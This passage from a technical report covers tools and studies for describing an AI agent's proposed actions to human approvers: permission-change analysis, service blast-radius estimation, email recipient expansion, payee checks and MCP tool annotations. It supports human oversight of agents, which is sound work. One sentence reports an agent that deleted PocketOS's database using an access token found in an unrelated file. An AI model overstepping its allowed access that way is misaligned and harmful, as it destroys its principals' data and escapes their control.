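2. It evaluates each attempt under the current policies, including any that the resource inherits from a parent folder or organisation. The rules may have changed since the attempt, and without this step the simulator would blame the proposed edit for those earlier changes.
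3. It evaluates each attempt again under the proposed policy.
4. It lists the attempts whose results differ, as access gained or revoked. If it can determine only one of the two results, it labels the change "potentially" gained or revoked.

Replaying the log is a good way to find out whether a change will stop something that works now. If the charity removes a permission that its nightly backup needs, the log will include last night's backup, and the replay will show that the backup would lose access.

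The simulator is a poor way to find new access because it replays only logged requests, and Ida has never tried to open the donor list. It also takes a proposed policy as its input, so it can't directly test a change to group membership, which Google stores separately. Even if the charity tested an equivalent policy that gave Ida direct access to the three buckets, the simulator would list no access gained. An approval request should describe that result as "no logged request from the past 90 days would have a different outcome", because "nobody gains access" would be false.

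Replay can also miss lost access, for example when a tax program last ran 11 months ago and so is not in the log. Google also lets one account issue restricted, short-lived credentials to another. If the issuing account loses its role, the other account loses access too, but the simulator does not report this.

The simulator also covers only certain types of resource and cannot evaluate conditions. The simulation fails if a project or organisation has more than 5,000 log entries for the period. Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access* command replays only the latest 1,000 entries. A separate simulator for denial rules can use logs that end up to 10 days before the simulation. Google Cloud warns that this simulator compares the new result with the logged one, even if access has changed since.

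The simulator also returns "unknown" when the account that runs it lacks permission to view a group's members or a role's details. An agent with suitably narrow permissions would often get that result. The host application could instead run the simulation through its own account, with permission to read policies and groups but not change them.

### Listing every new permission with Margrave

A program can also compare two policies as logical statements, which covers requests that nobody has made or thought of. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced Margrave, a tool that does this. Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". It then combines the old and new diagrams into one that ends in pairs of results, such as "deny,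 then permit". The paths to pairs that change from another result to "permit" show every kind of request that the new policy newly allows.

In one example, a university's policy lets faculty assign both internal grades and the external grades that go on a student's record. An administrator adds teaching assistants, who should handle only internal grades, but carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight newly permitted combinations of role, action and grade, four of which involve external grades. The administrator can catch the mistake by noticing external grades on the list, without having to write a rule in advance about who may assign them.

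Fisler and colleagues also tested Margrave on the policy of a working program for managing academic conferences. Margrave compared two versions of the policy in 2 milliseconds, but it handled only part of XACML, the standard policy language, and left out complex conditions. It printed rows such as `00100101 N->P`, which the researchers considered too raw for ordinary users.

### How Zelkova compares two policies

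AWS built a tool called Zelkova for its own policy language. Zelkova translates each policy into a formula about a request's principal, action, resource and conditions. The formula is true if at least one "allow" rule matches the request and no "deny" rule does. To look for new access, a logic solver can then search for a request that satisfies this:

```
(new policy allows it) AND NOT (old policy allows it)
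```

If the solver proves that no request fits, the change grants no new access. If it finds one, that request is an example of the new access.

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues compare two policies for a university course. The first lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. The second lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Suppose an agent proposes to replace the first policy with the second. Strangers would gain access to the answers, because the second policy denies that access only to students. The change may still look stricter, because the first policy contains no denial.

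In a sample of a million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. It returned "unknown" when a policy contained something it could not handle or when the solver ran out of time. That early version could report that one policy was more permissive than another but could not yet show the user an example request. Someone deciding whether to approve a permission change would find the example more useful than the comparison.

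### Checks in IAM Access Analyzer

Identity and Access Management (IAM) Access Analyzer is an AWS service that uses Zelkova to help customers examine their policies. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced checks that companies can run before they put a policy into use. One of them compares an updated policy with the existing one. It returns PASS if the update allows no new access and FAIL if it might (AWS, *CheckNoNewAccess*).

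When the check returns FAIL, it identifies the rules responsible but does not return an example request or a list of people who gain access. A host application can use the result to determine that a change needs approval, but it needs another source to describe the change's effects.

A PASS can also give false reassurance, because the check compares only two policy documents. If the charity used AWS and added Ida to a group that already had access to the donor list, Ida would gain access, but the check would still pass because neither document would change.

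Another part of Access Analyzer answers the question "who has access?", which is closer to what an approver needs. A policy might allow requests from networks A and B, allow requests from organisation 2, and then deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. Working out the result takes some thought. Access Analyzer reduces it to three statements:

- Requests from network A have access.
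- Requests from organisation 2 have access.
- Requests from network B have access if they come from organisation 1.

The second statement is slightly too broad, since the policy denies organisation 2 when it uses network B. The method allows such false alarms but guarantees that the statements cover every request the policy allows. A program could run it on the old and new policies and show the approver any statement that appears only in the new policy's list. It should still compare the policies directly, because a broad statement that appears in both lists could cover access that only the new policy allows.

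### When several policies apply

Access often depends on several policies. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role named Ace that belongs to one AWS account and requests read access to a storage bucket in another. The bucket's policy can give Ace's account access to the bucket, and Ace's own policy can give Ace access to it. AWS allows the request if both policies exist and refuses it if only one does.

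So the same edit to Ace's policy can do nothing or let Ace read the bucket, depending on the policy of the bucket's owner, which may be another company. If the host application cannot read the owner's policy, the accurate description is "lets Ace read the bucket if its owner also allows this".

Checking each policy separately gives the wrong answer even when both are available. The bucket's policy names the account and not Ace, so checking it alone would suggest that Ace has no access. Barnett and colleagues built a model that follows the delegation from the bucket to the account and from the account to Ace. In about 1,500 test cases, its results always matched those of the program that makes AWS's real access decisions. AWS's documentation had failed to cover two unusual situations, so someone who followed it exactly would have got those wrong. AWS has since corrected it.

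The model answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds. One team at Amazon uses it to check whether proposed changes to company-wide access limits would grant access that nobody should have or remove access that programs need.

The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* describes a simplified version of Zelkova that the speakers built, and argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this problem. That argument is reasonable for a case like Ida's, where a short program that follows group memberships finds everything. A solver is more useful when wildcards, conditions and denials overlap, because a person or a simple program can easily overlook a combination.

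### Rights that lead to further rights

All of these methods can correctly list what a change allows and still understate what someone could do with it. Suppose an agent asks for permission to edit the code of a program that runs on the company's cloud account. If that program has permission to read payroll records, anyone who can edit its code can make it copy those records, even though the request may sound routine.

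To find such cases, a program can start with the rights that the change grants, add any further rights that someone could obtain by using them, and repeat until it finds nothing new. The description could then read, "Lets the agent edit the report program, and through it read all payroll records." The program needs a list of the ways one right can lead to another, and it can miss effects if the list is incomplete. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no procedure can trace such chains correctly for every possible access-control system, but a program can do it for many real systems because their rules are simpler.

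A cruder safeguard is to keep a list of permissions that always need attention. In an example from AWS, a check rejects a policy because it includes permission to stop or delete the log of activity in the account. That permission would let someone hide what they did next, even though it exposes no data.

Some chains of access depend on what files contain, which access rules do not describe. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. If `bank-exports` contains a saved password, read access to that bucket could give Ida access to whatever the password opens. To warn about this, a program would have to search the files for passwords and keys.

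### Whether people read access rules correctly

In an experiment by Reeder and colleagues, one task asked participants to give a user named Jana access to a file. Jana belonged to two groups, one that was allowed to use the file and one that was denied access, and Windows gave priority to the denial. Many participants added a rule that allowed Jana to use the file and assumed they had finished, but the group's denial still blocked her. Windows could display the effective permissions, but only after three clicks.

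An earlier study suggested that showing effective permissions helps a great deal. *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) describes a grid with people along one side, files along the other, and coloured squares showing whether each person could use each file. In a test with 36 participants, people did far better on a broad range of tasks with the grid than with the Windows XP display, which lists rules.

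But Bauer (2009) explains in *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* that the researchers had changed both the display and how the system resolved conflicts between rules, so they could not tell which change had helped. The experiment with Jana's task was designed to separate the two. It had 54 participants with little experience of setting permissions, in three groups of 18. One group used the ordinary Windows display, one used the grid with Windows' rules, and one used the grid with new rules, under which a rule about a specific person usually overrides a rule about a group.

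The rules greatly affected accuracy even when the display stayed the same. On tasks where participants had to resolve a conflict themselves, the new rules improved accuracy by up to 78%. Each set of rules did best on tasks that required its default result, so the new rules weren't better on every task.

A participant using the grid with Windows' rules could see that Jana still had no access, but clicking Jana's square did not change it. This suggests that a display of effective permissions can reveal a mistake without making clear how to correct it. The reason in Ida's approval request, that all web editors belong to the fundraising group, is meant to make the correction clear, but neither experiment tested that kind of explanation.

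Permissions were also the main task for participants in both studies, whereas someone who approves an agent's actions is often busy with something else. *Studying Access-Control Usability in the Lab*, by Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues, reports four studies of a display meant to keep people aware of their access policy during other work. Problems with the method affected the results of all four, so the studies offer little guidance on whether a busy approver would notice the donor list. Studies of phone app permission dialogs, covered in a later section, come closer to that situation.

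## Estimating which services a change can affect

A permission change can also break services that seem unrelated to it. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many websites saw an error page because Cloudflare, whose network carries those sites' traffic, could not deliver it. Prince (2025) writes in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a permission change in one of the company's database systems triggered the failure.

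Large companies split their software into services, separate programs that each do one job, such as taking payments or sending email. A service dependency graph maps these services, with an arrow from each one to every service it uses. A program can use the graph to estimate a change's blast radius, the systems and users it can affect.

### Following the arrows backward

Suppose a ferry company has eight services, and an agent proposes to upgrade `fares`, which calculates ticket prices:

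```
booking    -> fares
refunds    -> fares
screens    -> fares
website    -> booking
app        -> booking
kiosks     -> booking
phone-desk -> refunds
```

To list the services that the upgrade could affect, a program follows the arrows backward:

1. It finds the services that use `fares` directly. There are three: `booking`, `refunds` and `screens` (the displays in the ports).
2. It finds the services that use those three, which adds `website`, `app`, `kiosks` and `phone-desk`.
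3. It repeats the search until it finds nothing new. No service uses the last four, so it stops with seven.

The program adds each service only once, so the search ends even if two services use each other. If the graph includes databases, the same search can find programs outside a Terraform configuration that would lose their data if Terraform replaced a database.

### Where the arrows come from

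| Source | Evidence for an arrow | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request traces | One service's work on a request starts work in another | Rare calls, services without tracing, work that passes through queues |
| Configuration | A file gives one service the address of another | Retries, background jobs, addresses that a program works out as it runs |
| Network flows | One program opens a connection to another | Rare calls, and the true endpoints when the network rewrites addresses |
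| Declared ownership | A team lists what its service uses | Anything the team forgot or has not updated |

In tracing, each request carries an identifier from service to service. Each service records its step, called a span, and the earlier span that caused it, called the parent. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) describes building a graph by adding an arrow between two services whenever a span in one has its parent in the other.

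The identifier often gets lost. Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Backstitch*, found at least one such break in 673 of 1,133 services at a large video platform. Typically, a service puts a task in a queue without the identifier, and the worker that picks up the task appears to start a new request. The task still succeeds, so no test fails, but the graph can be missing an arrow. Their repair system, which uses an AI agent, cut the rate of breaks from 20.12% to 8.55% over 112 days.

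Network monitoring doesn't need the services' cooperation, but it struggles when a network replaces a program's address with a shared one, a common practice called address translation. In *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple*, Landau, Blanken and colleagues (2025) tested four tools on three sample applications with 16 to 34 dependencies each. The table gives the range of recall for each tool:

| Tool | No translation | Translation on the company's servers | Translation at the cloud provider too |
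|---|---|---|---|
| Caretta | 79–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Coroot | 79–100% | 75–88% | 0–19% |
| DeepFlow | 52–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ripple (the researchers' own) | 71–100% | 71–100% | 71–100% |

Even without translation, no tool found more than 79% of the dependencies in one application, because some of its services exchanged no traffic during the test. A ferry company that recorded one day of traffic could likewise miss a monthly invoice run. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports finding 32 dependencies among 20 services in three minutes, but the test called every service at a steady rate, so it provides no evidence about rare calls.

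Some dependencies involve no call between services. Two services that write to the same database table can corrupt each other's data, but a graph of direct calls, such as the one in *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025), has no arrow between them. *The Microservice Dependency Matrix* (2023) therefore maps shared data as well as calls. Services also rely on DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses, but call graphs usually omit it. If a clerk copies prices from `fares` every Friday to print a brochure, the company will know about that dependency only if someone writes it down.

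*Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) collects real failures of this kind. In March 2023, an automatic operating system update took 50–60% of the monitoring company Datadog's Kubernetes servers offline, although no application's code mentioned that system. Renaming a metric can also silently disable an alarm that still uses the old name.

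### How accurate the lists are

Adding arrows reduces missed effects but can greatly increase false alarms. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018) measured this trade-off in ten Java programs. The researchers planted small errors in the code, searched backward through its methods (named blocks of code) to predict which tests would fail, and ran the tests.

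How well the method works depends heavily on how the software is built. In a program called Gson, a basic graph found 58% of the failing tests for one type of error (recall), and 43% of its predictions were correct (precision). Adding arrows for methods that other code can inherit raised recall to 94% but lowered precision to 17%. The same addition made little difference in SonarQube, where recall went from 82% to 85% and precision from 70% to 69%.

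Seedat tested a similar search on a payment system with 13 parts, including settings and tests as well as services. Following the arrows gave 93% precision and 79% recall. When Seedat also counted parts whose text resembled the changed part's, recall rose to 100% but precision fell to 45%. The test covered only five changes, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on other systems.

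Neither study measured failures spreading between live services. Landau and colleagues used services, but they tested whether the arrows were correct, and a failure won't necessarily spread along a correct arrow.

### Weighting the list by the people affected

A list of seven services gives a busy website the same importance as a display in a port. A weighted estimate adds the chance that each service fails and the number of people who use it:

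```
expected impact = sum over services of
                  (chance that the service fails × people who use it)
```

Suppose the upgrade has a 10% chance of breaking `fares`. If `fares` breaks, `booking` always fails because it can't work without prices. `refunds` fails half the time, and `screens` fails one time in five because it can usually show sailings without prices. The other four fail whenever the service they use fails.

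| Service | Chance of failure | People per hour | Expected people affected per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fares` | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| `booking` | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| `refunds` | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| `screens` | 2% | 500 | 10 |
| `website` | 10% | 3,000 | 300 |
| `app` | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| `kiosks` | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| `phone-desk` | 5% | 180 | 9 |
| **Total** | | | **570** |

The table counts people only at the service they use directly. Otherwise, someone who bought a ticket on the website would count three times, at `website`, `booking` and `fares`.

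The total of 570 people an hour is an average over very different outcomes. The upgrade has a 90% chance of affecting nobody, but if it breaks `fares`, it affects an average of 5,700 people an hour. An approver who sees only "570" could mistake a large, unlikely problem for a small, certain one.

A fallback lowers the estimate. If `booking` can use yesterday's saved prices, and this works in four out of five failures, its chance of failure drops from 10% to 2%. The chances for `website`, `app` and `kiosks` also drop, and the total falls to 130. The unweighted list still contains seven services.

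Fallbacks can fail in ways their designers did not expect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a support site that was supposed to bypass an account-data system if that system's responses were unsuccessful. During an outage in October 2025, the system returned invalid responses, so the bypass did not take effect and customers could not open support cases.

The 2% figure also assumes that the saved prices are no more likely to fail when `fares` does. Suppose both are on the same database server, and if the upgrade breaks `fares`, there is a 50% chance that it also overloads that server. When the server is overloaded, the fallback always fails, so the chance that `booking` fails is 5% + (5% × 20%) = 6%, and the total rises to 350. Adding up the rows is still correct when services fail together, but the shared server makes the earlier probabilities wrong.

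In June 2025, an outage at another cloud provider took down many of Cloudflare's products for 2 hours and 28 minutes. The products all relied on one storage service, which ran partly on that provider's cloud (Cloudflare, 2025).

The probabilities are the hardest part to supply. According to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026), a faulty software change ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. In November 2026, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity exposed the fault. More than 80% of the servers in a key network gateway stopped responding, which disrupted Outlook, Teams and Copilot. An estimate based on those first three months would have put the risk of an outage close to zero.

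Seedat's method gives each item a score that shrinks with each step away from the change, so it doesn't need probabilities. The scores can help sort a list, but distance from the change doesn't reliably predict harm.

### How a routine change stopped Discord's calls

On 25 March 2026, a change to one part of the chat service Discord left most users unable to start or join calls for over three hours. Discord's report, *You've Got (Too Much) Mail* (Ingram and Birarda, 2026), traces how the failure spread.

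Discord keeps a record, called a session, for every connected device. Its engineers wanted to run the session service on fewer, larger servers. The configuration update removed half of the servers in one of three zones before they could hand over their sessions, which ended 17% of all sessions at once. Several things then went wrong:

1. The disconnected devices all tried to reconnect. The servers that handle connections in that zone ran out of memory and cut off the zone's remaining users.
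2. Calls emptied and re-formed, so the 15 servers that route voice calls had to open a flood of connections to Discord's media servers, of which there are more than 25,000.
3. Inside the routing program, new connections had to pass through a process that handles one message at a time, and its queue grew faster than it could work.
4. The routing servers' regular signal that they were available went through the same process. After 60 seconds without a signal, a server dropped off the list of available ones. Only one recovered by itself.

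The engineers discovered this bottleneck during the outage. A service graph could have included arrows from the routing servers to the media servers and to the list of available servers, but it would not have shown that both depended on one queue inside the program.

A backward search from the session service might also have missed the routing servers. In the chain Ingram and Birarda describe, services that call the routing servers overloaded them, so the failure spread forward, from callers to the servers they call. To catch such failures, a tool has to search in both directions, which makes the list of services that might be affected much longer.

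A description of the immediate effect would have been easier to produce: "Stops half of the session servers in one zone, which hold 17% of all sessions." Discord's deployment system already counted what was running on each server. The company has since added a check that rejects such a change until the servers have handed over their sessions.

### Wording the result

A reachable service is one that a change may affect. The ferry company's upgrade can reach seven services, but there is a 90% chance that it will affect none of them, so saying that it "affects seven services" would be false.

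The graph also doesn't show how severe each effect would be or how long it would last, and both varied in the AWS outage. The outage began when faulty automation left an empty DNS record for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. AWS restored DynamoDB in under three hours. Customers' running servers were unaffected throughout, but problems with starting new ones lasted about 14 hours. The outage also stopped some customers in every region of the world from querying Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia.

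In a large company, the list can be too long to mean much. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) describes data covering more than 17,000 services at Alibaba and 18,500 at Meta. If most of them use the same login service, "may affect 15,000 services" would be true of every change to it, from a corrected spelling mistake to a deletion. A useful description names the few most important services and the path to each, so that someone who knows the system can check it. For the ferry company, it could read:

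"This action upgrades `fares`. If the upgrade fails, the website, app and kiosks cannot sell tickets, which would affect about 5,500 people an hour (`website`, `app` and `kiosks` → `booking` → `fares`). Four other services depend on `fares` and may be affected. This list comes from 30 days of request traces and does not cover shared databases. How long a failure would last is unknown."

The description should also include a warning if the tools for undoing the change depend on the service being changed. GitHub found this problem in its own systems and now restricts which services its deployment tools can rely on, according to InfoQ's *Discord Reveals How a Hidden Circular Dependency Triggered Its March Voice Outage* (2026).

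When nobody can estimate the risk well, an approver can ask for a gradual rollout. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies a change to a few servers first and checks for problems before continuing. It also checks other services whose behavior has tended to change with that of the changed service, since the person making the change may not know about them. Engineers had begun to ignore checks that often raised false alarms, so Meta cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year.

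## Showing recipients and payments before they go out

A company can stop a gradual rollout when a check fails, but it can't take back an email that has arrived and often can't reverse a bank transfer. The text of a message and the sum of a payment are easy to describe because the tool call usually contains them exactly, but the call often doesn't make clear who will receive the message or the money.

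### Expanding a mailing list

Suppose a museum employee asks an agent to send a draft budget to the team planning an exhibition. The agent proposes this:

```
send_email(
    to = "exhibition-team@museum.example",
    subject = "Draft budget",
    attachments = ["budget-v3.xlsx"]
)
```

The call contains one address. To find out who would receive the email, a program can do the following:

1. Collect every address in the "To", "Cc" and "Bcc" fields.
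2. Replace each mailing list with its members. If a member is itself a list, expand that too, but open each list only once in case two lists contain each other.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Compare the domain of each address (the part after the @) with the domains that the museum owns, and mark the rest as external.
5. Mark any list that the program can't open as "membership unknown".

Here the list contains 40 people and three smaller lists, which have 70, 95 and 22 members. That makes 227 entries, of which 13 are repeats, so the email would reach 214 people. The approval request could read, "Sends the draft budget to 214 people. Nine are outside the museum: six at Brightline Design and three at Calder Builders."

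The company names matter more than the number of external recipients. An employee who knows that Calder is bidding for the construction work will see at once that it shouldn't receive the budget, but might think "9 external" is normal for an exhibition.

Comparing email domains is a rough way to identify outsiders. A contractor with a museum address would count as internal, and a curator's personal Gmail address would count as external. If the museum's shop uses a second domain, the program has to be set up to treat that domain as internal.

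The count can also be too low for reasons that no comparison of addresses will reveal:

- **Hidden membership.** The owner of a list can hide its members, and a list run by another organisation is usually closed to outsiders.
- **Forwarding.** A recipient's mailbox may automatically forward everything to another address, and any of the 214 people can forward the email by hand.
- **Links.** If the email contains a link to the budget and the file is open to anyone who has the link, the audience is whoever obtains the link. A program can look up the file's sharing setting and include it in the description.

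"Reaches at least 214 people" is safer wording than "reaches 214 people" when the program has found a list it hasn't expanded or a link anyone can open. Lists can change while the request waits for an answer, so the host application should expand them again just before sending. Even a complete list of recipients doesn't show how they will react. Some of the museum's staff, for example, might read the draft as a sign of job cuts.

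### Warnings in Outlook and Gmail

Email programs already show some of this information. Outlook displays notices called MailTips while someone is writing a message. As Microsoft's *MailTips in Exchange Online* explains, Outlook sends the recipients to a server, which returns any tips that apply. One tip warns that a list is large, by default when it has more than 25 members. Another gives the number of external recipients on a list, but only if an administrator has turned it on. With the default settings, the museum employee would learn that the list is large but not that it includes outsiders.

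The server reads the size of the list from stored data instead of counting the members each time. A background process updates this data periodically, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *MailTips* (2020) advises administrators not to expect perfect accuracy. If someone added the three builders this morning, the stored figure might not include them yet.

A missing tip is also hard to interpret. Outlook shows no tips when offline. It skips the external-recipient tip for some lists that other organisations host, and skips tips for certain automatically generated lists if expanding them would take more than 150 lookups. A host application that uses this service should report "not checked" rather than "no external recipients" in such cases.

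Whether an address counts as external can depend on how an app checks it. According to a notice from Microsoft, Outlook's phone apps used to check with the server, but compared domains when the phone was offline.

Google's *Email threads with recipients outside your organization will be labeled "External"* (2021) describes a label that Gmail puts on the whole thread when any recipient is outside the organisation, and a warning banner that appears when someone replies to an outsider. Administrators can turn the label and banner off together. Gmail does not apply the label to an organisation's secondary domains, which avoids false alarms about the museum's shop. Google has since added a similar badge to documents, including those shared with groups or chat spaces that are open to outsiders.

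Both companies designed these warnings for a person who is writing an email. When an agent sends a message through an API, nobody has it open in Outlook or Gmail, so the host application has to look up the recipients and put the result in the approval request.

### How often messages reach the wrong person

Misdirected messages are among the most common data breaches that organisations report. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) received 6,521 valid notifications in 2025, half of which arose from post, email or other correspondence sent to the wrong recipient. In the United Kingdom, misdirected email was the most common type of incident reported to the regulator in the last three months of 2024, at 21% of the total, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). It was also the most common type reported to Guernsey's regulator in early 2026 (ODPA, *Encouraging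 signs in latest personal data breach statistics*).

Human error caused 193 of 532 reported data breaches, according to Australian privacy commissioner Kind's *Latest notifiable data breach statistics for January to June 2025*. Emails sent to the wrong recipient made up 44% of those 193, according to law firm Sparke Helmore's summary, *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard*. That is about 85 breaches, or 16% of all those reported.

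These figures don't show how often people misaddress email, because nobody counted the messages that went to the right place. They also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed or that an organisation considered too minor to report. Ireland and Australia have different rules on what to report, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Australian data suggests that an approval request has to identify the recipient as well as give a recipient count. OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025) lists 71 breaches in which someone emailed personal information to the wrong recipient, and the median number of people affected was one. A typical case might be a letter about one patient that goes to another patient, and a recipient count of "1" would not reveal that mistake.

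Another 13 breaches happened because the sender failed to use "Bcc", which hides recipients from one another. These breaches affected a median of 47 people each. An approval request for a message to many separate addresses should therefore state whether the recipients will see each other's addresses.

### Predicting a wrong addressee

A program can also look for recipients who don't fit the message. Carvalho and Cohen (2007), in *Preventing Information Leaks in Email*, describe a 2001 case in which the office of California's governor meant to send confidential data on electricity purchases to its staff but sent it to some reporters on its press list. To detect such mistakes, they built a program that learns from a person's past email. It checks whether the new message resembles earlier ones to each recipient, how often the sender and recipient write to each other, and which recipients usually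 appear together.

They tested it on the email of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose messages became public during a fraud investigation. Because real mistakes are hard to collect, they added one wrong recipient to each test message. They usually chose someone whose address began with the same letters as a real recipient's, to imitate an email program that completes an address incorrectly. The program then picked the recipient who seemed least likely to belong:

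| Method | Wrong recipients found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 41% |
| Text of the messages | 56% |
| Text and patterns of contact | 81% |

The program did much worse on two real mistakes that Carvalho and Cohen found in the Enron archive. In 100 attempts, it never identified either mistake, because both messages had gone to addresses new to the sender and the program had learned only from mistakes involving known contacts. After Carvalho and Cohen added unfamiliar addresses to the training examples, it found one mistake in 89% of attempts and the other in 25%. The second message had 44 recipients, four of them new to the sender, and the program could only guess among those four. The change also lowered its score on the planted mistakes from 81% to 76%.

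Every test message contained a mistake, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. Zilberman, Shabtai and Rokach measured them in *Analyzing Group Communication for Preventing Data Leakage via Email*, also by planting wrong recipients in Enron messages. If the sender and recipient had exchanged email before, they compared the new message with those past messages. If not, they checked whether the two had written to other people about the same topics.

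| Recipient | Wrong recipients caught | Correct recipients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the sender | 94.6% | 39.8% |
| New to the sender | 50.7% | 40.0% |

Suppose the museum's staff send messages to 10,000 known recipients, 10 of them by mistake. At these rates, the program would catch nine of the mistakes but also flag nearly 4,000 correct recipients, so staff would soon learn to dismiss the warning.

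People may still welcome a better version. Zilberman and colleagues summarise a later trial of Carvalho's method in the email program Thunderbird, in which more than 15% of users said it had prevented a real mistake. Over 80% would have kept using it with some improvements. Companies now sell similar tools. One from Trend Micro learns each user's usual pattern of contacts and warns the user before it delivers an email that doesn't fit.

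Unlike these programs, a host application can compare the address with what the user asked for. If the user wrote "send this to Priya", the application can look up every Priya in the user's contacts. The approval request might then read, "Sends the contract to Priya Nair at Northgate Bank. You have never emailed this address. You have emailed Priya Shah, a colleague, 112 times." These statements are facts, so the request is not a false alarm even if the recipient is correct.

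### Facebook prompts that showed the audience

Several field studies have tested whether people change their minds when they can see who will receive something. In the summer of 2012, researchers recruited Facebook users in Pittsburgh and Syracuse and installed a browser extension. When some participants wrote a post, the extension showed them five profile pictures, picked at random from everyone who would be able to see the post, with a line of text about the audience. For others, it delayed the post by ten seconds, during which they could cancel or edit it.

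Only six of the 21 people who completed the study had the profile pictures, and the researchers interviewed five of them. One cancelled a couple of posts, including a snide remark she dropped when a colleague's picture appeared. Another restricted the audience of a post after seeing someone she didn't recognise. The other three reported little effect, and two of them had mostly ignored the pictures. The researchers did not claim that the pictures caused any change in behaviour, because the group was small and many other things could have affected what people posted.

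A six-week trial with 28 users then found that reminders about the audience could prevent unintended disclosures without being much of a burden, while participants found a delay both useful and annoying. *Not all my friends are friends* (Ghosh, 2021) applied audience reminders to posts that share a user's location. In its six-week study of 35 people, prompts named the groups who could see the post, to narrow the gap between the audience people had in mind and the real one.

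These results are encouraging but only loosely relevant to agents. The participants had just typed the words they were deciding about, whereas someone approving an agent's email may not have read it closely.

Random selection would also work badly for the museum. If the approval request showed five of the 214 recipients at random, it would have only about a one in five chance of including any of the nine outsiders. A program should show the recipients most likely to change the decision, in this case the outsiders.

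### Showing the amount and the payee

When a customer approves an online payment in the EU, the bank normally has to check the customer's identity in two ways, for example with a phone and a fingerprint. EU Regulation 2018/389 also requires the bank to tell the customer the amount and the payee. The approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and that payee, which the regulation calls "dynamic linking". An approval for an agent's tool call can work the same way, as a later section explains.

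Suppose an agent prepares a payment of €2,480 to a timber supplier. If malicious software replaces the supplier's account with another after the customer approves, the bank must reject the payment. But if the agent took the wrong account number from a forged invoice, the customer would approve the wrong payee and the code would still be valid.

The rule is looser for a batch of payments, where the code covers only the total and the list of payees. Moving €1,000 from one payee to another would change neither, so an approval request for a batch should show each amount. Banks can also skip the two-part check in some cases, such as small payments and payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted, so an agent with account access may be able to make some payments without that check.

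Even when the bank displays the details, a customer can easily overlook one changed digit in a long account number, so a program should compare the number with the one used in earlier payments. A warning such as "This account number differs from the one you used for your last 14 payments to this supplier" is much easier to act on than a row of digits.

### Checking the payee's name

For a long time, many banks used only the account number to direct a transfer and ignored the name the customer typed. In 2020, the UK's largest banks introduced Confirmation of Payee, a check that compares that name with the one on the account. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check for free before a customer approves a transfer in euros. The customer can still go ahead whatever the result.

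Each result needs different wording in an approval request. If the customer entered "Lowland Timber", the request could read:

| Result | Wording |
|---|---|
| Match | "The account is in the name Lowland Timber." |
| Close match | "The account is in the name Lowland Timber Trading, not Lowland Timber." |
| No match | "The account is not in the name Lowland Timber. The money may go to someone else." |
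| Check unavailable | "The bank could not check whose account this is." |

The check is only useful if the name comes from a reliable source. If the agent copies both the name and the account number from a forged invoice, they may well match, because the fraudster can put the real account holder's name on the invoice. The host application should use the name in the user's request or in the company's own supplier records.

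Fraud totals are a poor measure of how well the check works. In the UK, losses to scams in which victims approve the payment themselves rose in 2021, the year after the largest banks introduced the check, but they might have risen further without it. A criminal can still get around the check by opening an account in a plausible name or persuading the victim in advance to ignore the warning.

A correct name and amount can still leave out what the customer will pay later. If an agent signs up for a trial that costs €1 today and €49 a month from next month, the description "pays €1 to Streamline Ltd" is accurate but misleading. The host application can look for renewal terms on the order page, but it may miss them. Some charges are also added later, such as those a hotel adds after the guest leaves.

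The payment display also doesn't show whether the money is owed. The timber supplier may have sent the same invoice twice or delivered only half the order. A program can compare the invoice with earlier payments and the company's delivery records, then add a note to the display, such as "You paid an invoice with this number on 3 March", but a person has to inspect the wood if its quality is in dispute.

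## Side-effect labels declared by tools

To list an email's recipients, a host application first has to identify the tool as one that sends email. It can do this for its own tools, but many agents also use tools on outside servers through MCP, and the host application usually has no access to the code of those tools. It receives each tool's name, a written description, a list of accepted arguments, and sometimes annotations, which are labels that the tool's author attaches to it.

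### The four MCP annotations

Since March 2025, MCP has had four yes-or-no annotations about a tool's behaviour. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog lists them along with their defaults, the values that apply when an author leaves them out:

| Annotation | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change anything | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
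| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems, such as the web | Yes |

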